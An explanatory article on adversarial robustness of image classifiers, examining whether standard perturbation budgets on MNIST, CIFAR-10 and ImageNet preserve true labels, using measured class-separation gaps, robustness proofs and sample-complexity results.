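# Whether standard epsilon budgets preserve an image's true label

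## Perturbation budgets and the label they are meant to preserve

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-studied case, the model is an image classifier, a program (now nearly always a neural network) that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, and the attacker slightly changes the picture's pixels. Researchers who want classifiers to withstand such changes need to define which changes count. They usually choose a way to measure the distance between two images and a number, epsilon (ε), called the perturbation budget, and let the attacker make any change whose size is at most ε.

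The rule assumes that the budget is small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. If an attacker turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, then "5" is the correct answer and a classifier that gives it has made no mistake. The evidence on whether the standard budgets are small enough seems at first to conflict. Measurements on common datasets show that images of different classes are much further apart than the usual values of ε. Yet people asked to label altered images have sometimes seen a different class, or no class at all, after changes that stayed within budget.

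Most of this work uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its standard version has a thousand classes.

### Measuring a change

Computers commonly store the brightness of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An MNIST image has 784 such values. A colour pixel needs three values, for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000.

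Take a grey image of only four pixels, (0.0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), and change it to (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 1.0). The first pixel has gone up by 0.3, the third has gone down by 0.4, and the other two have stayed where they were. The literature measures the size of this change in three ways:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, here 0.4.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
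- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, here 2.

The three restrict an attacker quite differently. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an L∞ budget as a limit on each pixel with no limit on how many pixels change. An L0 budget works the other way round: in the definition that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses, the attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any value at all. The L2 distance sits somewhere in between, since, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, it can stay small when many pixels each change a little. (For colour images some papers count single colour values instead of whole pixels under L0. On MNIST the two counts agree.)

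None of these distances accounts for what the image shows. A change of 0.3 to a pixel counts the same whether the pixel is in an empty corner of a digit image or closes the digit's loop. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* left the search for a better distance to future work and kept these three because most existing work already used one of them.

The ε-ball of an image x is the set of all images within distance ε of x. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by as many as 8 steps on its 0-to-255 scale. That gives 17 options per value (fewer near black or white) and up to 17^3072 images in the ball, a number with about 3,780 digits. Neither a person nor a computer could check them all one by one.

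### The budgets in use

| Dataset | Distance | Usual budget | What the attacker may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 (also 0.1 and 0.4) | at 0.3, raise any black pixel to 0.3 and lower any white one to 0.7 |
| MNIST | L2 | 2 | switch four pixels fully from black to white, or move all 784 by about 0.07 |
| MNIST | L0 | about 25 pixels | give 25 of the 784 pixels any value |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 (2/255 in much certified work) | at 8/255, move every colour value by about 0.03 |
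| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | move one colour value by 0.5, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | move every colour value by about 0.016 |

The budgets for photographs are well settled. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, created a public leaderboard with budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and researchers still use these values to compare models in 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on that leaderboard, of which 98 are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget, 30 for ImageNet at 4/255, and 38 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at 8/255. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use 8/255 as the default for a new training method, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes that value as common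 in benchmarks of natural images.

Researchers who want mathematical proof of robustness often use smaller budgets on photographs, because proofs get harder as the budget grows. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) evaluated methods that aim for such proof at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, at 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and at only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used the same values.

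Budgets vary most on MNIST. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) both list 0.1 as the typical L∞ budget. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests every L∞ budget from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) uses L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, an L2 budget of 2 and an L0 budget of 25. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also uses an L2 budget of 2.0, and *σ-zero* (2024) uses L0 budgets of 24, 50 and 100. The assumption that a perturbation preserves the true label may well fail at an L∞ budget of 0.4 even if it is safe at 0.1, so any claim about "the MNIST budget" has to specify the number.

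### Robust accuracy, attacks and proofs

Write f(x) for the class that a classifier f gives to an image x, y for the label that x carries in the dataset, Δ for the change the attacker adds, and ‖Δ‖ for its size under the chosen distance. Tramèr and colleagues define the robust error of f as a probability over images drawn from the data:

robust error = Pr [ some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y ]

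One bad point anywhere in the ball costs the classifier the whole image. Since "no change" is also a permitted change, an image that f already gets wrong counts as an error too, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy is what remains: the share of test images that f gives their original label at every point of the ε-ball. Yang and colleagues call the same quantity astuteness. (Some researchers define robust error differently, with something other than y as the standard of correctness.)

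Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound they use attacks, which search the ball for a point where the network's answer changes. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones. The attacks can miss such a point, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high but never too low. In Bunzel's survey, the best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 93.6% without an attack.

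Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier computes limits on the network's output for any input in the ball, and if y scores above every other class even in the worst case within those limits, the network is proven robust on that image. Mao and colleagues give a toy example in which a network computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output. No inputs the attacker chooses can therefore make the output negative. Real verifiers do this layer by layer, with tighter limits and much more search. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which such a proof succeeds. It can understate the true robust accuracy because these limits tend to be loose.

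Accuracy under attack and provable accuracy can be very close. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the network that Melis and colleagues trained withstands AutoAttack on 94.64% of images and is provably robust on 93.98%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures are 36.69% and 35.84%. The gap can be much larger for networks that were not trained to be verifiable. The CIFAR-10 network used as the teacher in the same experiment withstood the attack on 41.99% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

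As for how to get such networks, the main method is adversarial training. At each step the training program runs an attack inside the ε-ball of a training image, finds a perturbed version on which the network's loss (its numerical measure of error) is high, and adjusts the network to lower the loss on that version. Teymourian and colleagues write the aim in the usual form, as a minimum over a maximum:

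minimise over networks f: the average over (x, y) of max{ loss( f(x + Δ), y ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε }

In adversarial training, an attack looks for the perturbation within the epsilon ball that maximizes the loss, and the training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained networks this way with an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Certified training replaces the attack with a computed upper bound on the loss over the ball, or combines the attack with such a bound, so that the trained network is easier to verify.

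### Where the assumption enters

Each of these definitions uses y for the true label of the original image. Mao and colleagues call a classifier robust at x if it outputs y for every permitted change, "where y is the ground truth label of x". The definition has no term for the true label of the changed image, so the score counts y as the correct answer at every point in the ball, whatever the image at that point shows. Adversarial training and certification use the same fixed label.

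Suppose the perturbation ball around a handwritten 3 contains an image that everybody reads as a 5. A classifier that answers "5" on that image loses credit for the original 3, while one that answers "3" is not penalized. A robustness certificate for the second classifier proves that it answers "3" everywhere in the ball, including on the 5. Adversarial training also pushes a network towards answering "3" whenever the attack lands near that image. Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when its true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not.

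Croce and colleagues take their perturbation thresholds from earlier literature, which they describe as having chosen them so that "the true label should stay the same" for every ordinary input. That the label does stay the same is an empirical claim about how people perceive images, and testing it requires a definition of "true label" that covers images outside any dataset.

Tramèr and colleagues define an image's true label using an oracle, O, an idealised judge who can look at any image and either give its true class or answer that it shows none of the classes, written ⊥. For digits, ⊥ covers scribbles, noise and strokes that could be anything. They assume that the oracle agrees with the dataset on every original image, which sets ordinary labelling mistakes aside. In practice, a group of people has to stand in for the oracle. In their experiments, the label counts as changed if at least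 70% of the human judges agree on a class other than the original. People agree closely on clean digits. All the judges gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered MNIST images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Altered images are harder to judge, and the result then depends somewhat on the threshold.

With an oracle in hand, each image has a label-changing distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the oracle assign it another class:

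ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

ε*(x) depends on the choice of distance and differs from image to image. A 1 may need only a short stroke to become a 7, while a 0 may be far from any other digit. ε*(x) also ignores ⊥, so it misses cases where an image becomes an unreadable smear well before it becomes a different digit.

The label-preservation assumption therefore needs two clauses. For every test image x,

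1. ε is smaller than ε*(x), and
2. no image in the ε-ball of x gets the answer ⊥.

Together they are equivalent to the statement that O answers y throughout the ball, which is exactly what the robustness score takes for granted.

When the first clause fails, the score counts a correct answer as wrong. When only the second fails, no answer is correct, because the standard classifier has to name one of the classes and cannot answer "none". The score still counts only y as correct, and adversarial training may then teach the network to assign y to an image in which people no longer see it. That seems less harmful than teaching it to call a 5 a 3, but few people would call it robustness.

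One counterexample is enough to break the "every test image" condition, but how often it breaks matters more in practice. Let p be the share of test images whose label-changing distance is at most ε. For each of these images, the ball contains a point that the oracle assigns to a class other than y. A perfect classifier, one that agrees with the oracle wherever the oracle names a class, must assign that point to the other class too, so the image counts against its robust accuracy, which is at most 1 − p. Any classifier scoring above 1 − p therefore gives wrong answers on some altered images that are scored as correct. Melis and colleagues have robustness proofs for 93.98% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, so if more than 6.02% of those images had a label-changing distance of 0.3 or less, the proofs would guarantee that the network misreads some digits.

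Like attacks on a network, human studies can give an upper bound on ε*(x) but not a lower bound. If people assign an image at distance d from x to another class, then ε*(x) is at most d. Showing that ε*(x) is larger than d would require ruling out a label change for every image in the ball, which no human study can do. A study that finds no changed labels may have missed the images that people would label differently, particularly if it used random noise or changes designed to fool a network rather than a person.

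### Noticeable, label-changing, far apart

The assumption that a budget preserves an image's true label is easily confused with two other claims about small changes. The more common one is that the changes are invisible. Teymourian and colleagues describe adversarial examples as often imperceptible to the human eye, and many readers will take that to be the purpose of a budget. That description is doubtful at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at spotting attacked images at small ε but drastically better at large ε, so changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice for an attack to succeed.

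*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated pictures, also avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible and measures distortion instead. On SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, its altered pictures average 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. SSIM is calculated by formula, and *RAID* does not infer a threshold of human vision from these scores.

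A visible change does not refute the assumption that the label is preserved. A photograph of a dog covered in coloured speckle still shows a dog. The security case for robustness does not depend on invisibility either. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real system whose attacker would be limited to indistinguishable changes and found no compelling example. A change that does alter the label may also go unnoticed without the original for comparison. Somebody who compares a 3 with the 5 made from it will notice the difference at once, but somebody who sees only the 5 may find nothing odd about it.

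The remaining claim concerns the distances between images already in a dataset. Yang and colleagues call a collection r-separated if any two images of different classes lie at least 2r apart. Label preservation, however, concerns all the possible images around each one, nearly all of which are not in any dataset. Separation is more practical to measure because a computer can calculate it from the pixel values and labels, without asking people what they see.

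## How far apart the classes lie in pixel space

If two images of different classes lie 0.2 apart and an attacker may change either by up to ε = 0.15, their ε-balls overlap. The attacker can turn either original into any image in the overlap. A classifier gives each image a single label, so its label for an image in the overlap must be wrong for at least one of the originals. If the originals lie more than 2ε apart, their ε-balls don't overlap and this conflict doesn't arise.

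The r-separation property requires images of different classes to lie at least 2r apart, so even one such pair closer than 2r breaks it, however far apart the other images are.

### The measured gaps

Yang and colleagues measured these distances under L∞ on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits from house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog and cat. They used Restricted ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. They compared each image with every training image of a different class to find the closest one. For the CIFAR-10 test set, this exact search took 450 million comparisons, 45,000 for each of the 10,000 images.

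| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 26,032 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 10,150 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in L∞ distance, which means the largest difference in any colour value is 54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A large L∞ gap can come from a single pixel. The MNIST gap is so wide because MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or close to white, and two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is dark in one and bright in the other.

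Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurements and got nearly the same figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their gaps for Restricted ImageNet are somewhat larger (0.235 and 0.271), perhaps because they prepared the images differently. They also report that the gap between the closest members of two CIFAR-10 classes averages 0.309 over all pairs of classes and is 0.211 for the closest pair.

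Not every dataset has such wide gaps. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured samples from several datasets and found a gap of only 0.07 for German Traffic Signs, a set of road-sign photographs. Two balls of radius 8/255 need 0.063. Since a sample offers fewer chances of a close pair than the full dataset, the full dataset may not pass. (For the same reason, their figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.88 and 0.27, are higher than those in the table.)

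The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN training image appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Two other SVHN images with different labels lie very close together because one is plainly mislabelled. Removing these three images out of 73,257 raises the gap from zero to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out three pictures that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy training images.

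Leaving out identical images with different labels seems reasonable, because no classifier can be right about both copies, even without an attacker. Such pairs are evidence of labelling errors and don't show whether a budget is too large. They are also rare. *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet. The duplicates in CIFAR-100 cast doubt on one of the figures from Park and colleagues, who report an L∞ gap of 0.067 for that dataset but an L2 gap of zero. Two images at L2 distance zero are identical, so their L∞ distance must also be zero.

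### Comparing the gaps with the budgets

Yang and colleagues report that the gaps are 3 to 7 times the usual ε. The margin is smaller than this suggests, because the balls stay apart only if the gap is more than 2ε. The table below divides each gap by 2ε, so any value above 1 means that the balls do not meet.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Training-to-training gap ÷ 2ε | Test-to-training gap ÷ 2ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
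| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.063 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.063 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 18 | 22 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.031 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

The smallest budgets for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet come from the original paper. The Restricted ImageNet classes also stay separated at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes are 54 steps apart, and an attacker who changes each image by 8 steps covers 16 of them.

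In MNIST, the L∞ balls around training digits of different classes don't overlap at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4 some do, because the image halfway between the two closest training digits of different classes is about 0.37 from each. Balls of radius 0.4 can overlap only if their centres are within 0.8 of each other. The average distance from a training digit to the nearest one of another class is 0.990, and no L∞ distance exceeds 1, so at most about 5% of training digits can have a neighbour of another class within 0.8. No test digit has a training digit of another class within that distance.

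Yang and colleagues do not report the distances between test images of different classes. Robust accuracy is measured on test images, so only conflicts between two test images could lower it. The test sets are smaller than the training sets and come from the same sources, so their closest pairs are probably no closer than those in the training sets.

The result also depends on the distance measure. Under L2, Park and colleagues found that the gap between MNIST classes is 2.398 among training digits and 2.775 between test and training digits. Tramèr and colleagues use an L2 budget of 2, which requires a gap of more than 4 to keep the balls around digits of different classes from overlapping. Under L0, the corresponding gaps are 44 and 47 pixels, but a budget of 25 pixels requires more than 50. MNIST is not separated at either budget, so no classifier can be robust on all its digits. CIFAR-10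 is separated under L2 at a budget of 0.5, since its gap is 2.830 and only 1.0 is required.

An L∞ budget of 0.5 is too large for any dataset. Every pixel value is at most 0.5 from mid-grey, so an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey rectangle. The classifier gives that rectangle a single label, so under this attack it can be right only about images of that class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy is at most 10%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this as a sanity check, because an evaluation is faulty if it gives accuracy better than random guessing at this budget.

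### Why a gap guarantees a robust classifier

A classifier can be correct throughout the balls around a collection of images only if balls from different classes don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient by constructing such a classifier.

Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest member of class i. Give each class the score

sᵢ(x) = Dᵢ(x) / r

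and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest score. The argument then has three steps.

1. If x belongs to class y, its own class has score 0, because x is its own nearest member. Every other class has a score of at least 2, because its nearest member is at least 2r away.
2. If an attacker moves x to x′, no score changes by more than dist(x, x′)/r. To see this, let z be the member of class i nearest to x′. By the triangle inequality, dist(x, z) is at most dist(x, x′) + dist(x′, z). The distance Dᵢ(x) cannot be more than dist(x, z), so it exceeds Dᵢ(x′) by at most dist(x, x′). The same reasoning with x and x′ exchanged limits the change in the other direction.
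3. A change of size at most r therefore raises the score of class y to at most 1 and lowers every other score to at least 1. Class y still has the smallest score.

Strictly, step 3 allows a tie, which the published proof does not address. If the gap is exactly 2r and the attacker moves the image by exactly r, both scores can equal 1. For example, a completely black image and a completely white one are exactly 1 apart, so they satisfy the definition with r = 0.5, but an attacker can turn both into the same grey. The guarantee holds if the gap is larger than 2ε, as it is in every table row with a value above 1.

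A small example has images of two pixels each. Class A contains (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), and class B contains (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7). The closest pair across the classes is (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.3), which are 0.6 apart under L∞, so r = 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 starts from (0.2, 0.4) and moves towards class B:

| Image | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score of A | Score of B | Answer |
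| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.20, 0.40), the original | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 | A |
| (0.45, 0.35), changed by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.17 | A |
| (0.50, 0.40), changed by 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| (0.55, 0.40), changed by 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.83 | B |

The attack fails with a budget of 0.25 but succeeds with 0.35. No other classifier could have prevented it from succeeding at 0.35, because (0.55, 0.40) is also within 0.35 of a member of class B.

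A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit to how fast its value can change, and step 2 shows that these scores are Lipschitz. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on data like this, and that training should aim for networks whose outputs change slowly near the data. Earlier work argued that a trade-off was unavoidable, but it used a theoretical distribution with overlapping classes, which these datasets do not resemble.

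The theorem concerns all members of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Applying the theorem to every possible photograph of a cat or a ship therefore requires a further assumption.

### Networks that had access to the test images

The classifier in the proof compares each image with every member of every class. To find out whether a neural network could do as well, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks and let the training procedure use the test images. They used robust self-training, which lowers a weighted sum of the loss on the original image and the loss on the worst perturbed version the attack finds. The table compares the results with those of networks of the same designs, trained by the same method without the test images. "Under attack" means a 10-step search for a perturbation that changes the answer.

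| Dataset and ε | With test images: accuracy | With test images: under attack | Without: accuracy | Without: under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.56% | 98.48% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 92.39% | 51.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 83.87% | 41.75% |

The figures on the left are evidence that the CIFAR-10 test images hardly conflict with one another at 8/255, which partly makes up for the missing distances. They also show that an ordinary network has enough capacity to fit nearly all these images and, judging by a ten-step attack, the balls around them. Ten steps is a short search, though, and when Yang and colleagues ran a stronger attack on their normally trained networks, robust accuracy usually fell by a further 1 to 5 percentage points. They did not certify the networks, and they trained none of this kind for Restricted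 ImageNet.

The networks provide little evidence about learning, since they had already been trained on the answers. The figures on the right are more informative. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the same paper withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. So the method could fit the balls around training images but often failed on those around new images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this difference. With TRADES, the best method, which penalises a network when its output changes inside the ball, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%.

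A network trained with a penalty on steep gradients had nearly the same measured rate of change as the adversarially trained one (28.5 against 26.2), but it withstood the attack on only 21% of the test images, so slowly changing outputs did not guarantee robustness on new images. Methods have improved a good deal since then, but the best CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% robust accuracy, still far below what the separation between classes permits.

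### Why such a classifier can be hard to learn

Yang and colleagues also measured the gaps after giving the images random labels, a control that shows separation is weak evidence about learning. The training-to-training gap fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST, from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.094 to 0.012 on SVHN. On Restricted ImageNet it fell to zero, because some duplicate images received different labels. They take the drop as evidence that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes.

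On CIFAR-10, however, even the random labels pass the test. Their gaps of 0.125 and 0.098 (test to training) are both larger than the 0.063 that 8/255 requires. By the theorem, there is a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image its random label and keeps that label throughout the ball. Nobody could learn to predict random labels for new images, so a gap cannot by itself make a classification task learnable. (Nor does it settle what people would see in the images inside the balls.)

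The proof's classification rule can be applied with only the training images, by giving each new image the class of the nearest one. Park and colleagues tried this under L∞ and classified 78.92% of MNIST test images correctly, but only 18.23% of those in CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. (The main text of their paper prints the error rates, 21.08% and 81.77%, under the heading of accuracy.) The rule can fail because a test image of a cat may be far from every training image of a dog but even further from every training image of a cat. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class is 0.479, and it falls only to 0.475 when the labels are random.

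Park and colleagues show that one simple rule fails on new images, but normally trained networks in the comparison above classify more than 80% of the same images correctly. Their result is therefore too narrow to support their conclusion that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is built into the pixel space after all.

#### The number of training images

Learning a robust classifier may take more data than learning an accurate one, even when the classes are well separated. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied linear classifiers, which divide the space along a flat boundary, and assumed that some such boundary separates the two classes and stays at least r away from every point. If the classes are also compact compared with the space between them, a standard method that puts the boundary as far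 as possible from both has an expected error of order 1/n after n training examples, regardless of the number of input values, d.

For robustness at radius r, every learning algorithm has some distribution of this kind on which its expected robust error is at least of order d/n. This is because the boundary has to be in almost exactly the right position, and the learner can find that position only from examples that lie close to it. If a flat boundary exists that stays r + γ away from every point, the robust error no longer grows with d and is of order 1/(γ²n) for a fixed overall scale of the data.

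CIFAR-10's gap is 3.4 times as large as it needs to be, but that isn't enough to place the dataset in the easy case. The result requires that much room on both sides of a flat boundary, which distances between pairs of images cannot establish.

Two results from 2026 apply to far more kinds of classifier. They use the VC dimension, v, of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign two labels in every possible combination. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, a number of training examples of order

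(v + log(1/δ)) / η

is enough to reach a robust error of at most η with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case, up to a constant factor, and the result holds for any rule about which changes the attacker may make. The best earlier bound could grow exponentially with v.

This is compatible with the finding about linear classifiers. On the hardest distributions, ordinary learning already needs a number of examples proportional to d, and robustness does not increase that number. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose distributions on which ordinary learning is easy, so that the additional examples needed for robustness can be seen.

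The new guarantee does not cover the usual form of adversarial training. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set can fail, even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. The 2026 methods instead train many robust classifiers on random selections of the training examples and take a majority vote. Each classifier may be wrong somewhere in nearly every ball, but they tend to be wrong at different points, so most of them are right at any one point.

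The number of classifiers can be a problem. Montasser proved that for some families, any method of this type needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 training runs, however much data it has. For v = 20, that is about two million, though many natural families need far fewer.

#### The size of the network

The theorem also leaves open how large a network has to be. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, reach quite different answers for training images and new images.

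A network can fit the training images robustly with a fairly modest number of parameters. Li and colleagues prove that, for two classes and a budget below a quarter of the gap between them, a network with on the order of N × d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can be robust on N training images of d values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so N × d is about 154 million.

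In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how the number of parameters needed for robustness depends on the ratio of the budget to half the gap. If the ratio is very small, robustness needs no more parameters than fitting the labels alone, up to logarithmic factors. The number grows as the ratio approaches 1, and at exactly 1 no continuous function can fit the labels robustly, because neighbouring balls touch. For CIFAR-10 under L2, the ratio is 0.5/1.415, or about 0.35. One of their lower bounds shows that some datasets with that ratio and CIFAR-10's dimensions require at least 384 units in the network's first layer, which is not many.

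For new images, however, Li and colleagues prove that a network may need a number of parameters exponential in d to achieve low robust error, even when the classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them perfectly. Their proof uses a grid of points that lie almost on a flat surface, each a tiny distance above or below it depending on its class. The surface classifies every point correctly, but an attacker can push any of them across it. A robust classifier must therefore bend its boundary around each point. Because the classes can follow any pattern, the network must be able to produce an enormous number of different boundaries. With ten input values and five positions along each of nine axes, the grid has about two million points.

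Li and colleagues present this as a reply to the argument that separation makes robustness achievable in practice. The scores in the existence proof change slowly, but a network of realistic size may be unable to approximate them. Real photographs probably require a smaller network than the grid does, because they do not fill the whole pixel space. If the images lie on a surface with k dimensions, the size needed is roughly exponential in k instead of d, and Li and colleagues cite an estimate that k is about 10 for MNIST. The lower bound is still exponential in k, but it describes the worst arrangement of classes, and nobody has shown that images of cats and ships are arranged that way.

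Training can run into difficulties long before the budget reaches the limit set by class separation. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compared different training budgets with that limit. The best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with a budget less than a fifth of the limit, while the best on a simple two-dimensional dataset came with a budget about twice the limit.

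## Whether the measured gaps hold beyond the dataset

The gaps between classes are minimums over the images in a dataset, so adding images can shrink them but never widen them. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements therefore do not imply perfect robust accuracy over the distribution behind the dataset (the probability of each image-label pair). But they argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. The CIFAR-10 test set supports this. None of its 10,000 images lies within 0.063 of a training image from another class. If 0.03% of new images did, a test set of this size would have only about a 5% chance of containing none.

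The rarity of close pairs does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, though. Suppose every image consisted of 3,072 random values and a coin toss decided its label, cat or dog. No classifier could expect to be right more than half the time. Yet the chance that two such images lie within 0.063 of each other is below 1 in 10^2800, so any dataset of them would look perfectly separated. CIFAR-10 photographs are not random noise, and ordinary networks predict their labels well. But with this many pixel values, sampled images lie far apart whether or not a robust classifier exists, so showing that one exists requires other evidence.

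### Counting the conflicts

A single close pair breaks separation but may cost a classifier only one image. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated how many images any classifier must lose. If the ε-balls of two images from different classes meet, every classifier fails on at least one of the two. Now pair up such images so that no image belongs to two pairs. Each pair costs at least one error. With k images in each of two classes, and m the largest possible number of pairs,

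lowest possible robust error = m / 2k

Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, to prove that some classifier reaches this figure exactly. Here, the penalty for moving an image onto one from the other class is 0 if their balls meet and 1 otherwise. For a finite set of images, the result amounts to an older theorem about matching, that the largest number of conflicting pairs with no image in common equals the smallest number of images whose removal leaves no conflicting pairs.

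Take six images of one pixel each. Class A has brightness 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, and class B has 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95.

| ε | Pairs whose balls meet | Most pairs without a shared image | Lowest possible robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 |
| 0.26 | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |

At ε = 0.10, both conflicts involve the image at 0.50. The smallest gap is only 0.05, so the classes already fail the separation test at this budget. However, a classifier that assigns A below 0.60 and B above it gets only the image at 0.50 wrong and is correct throughout the other five balls.

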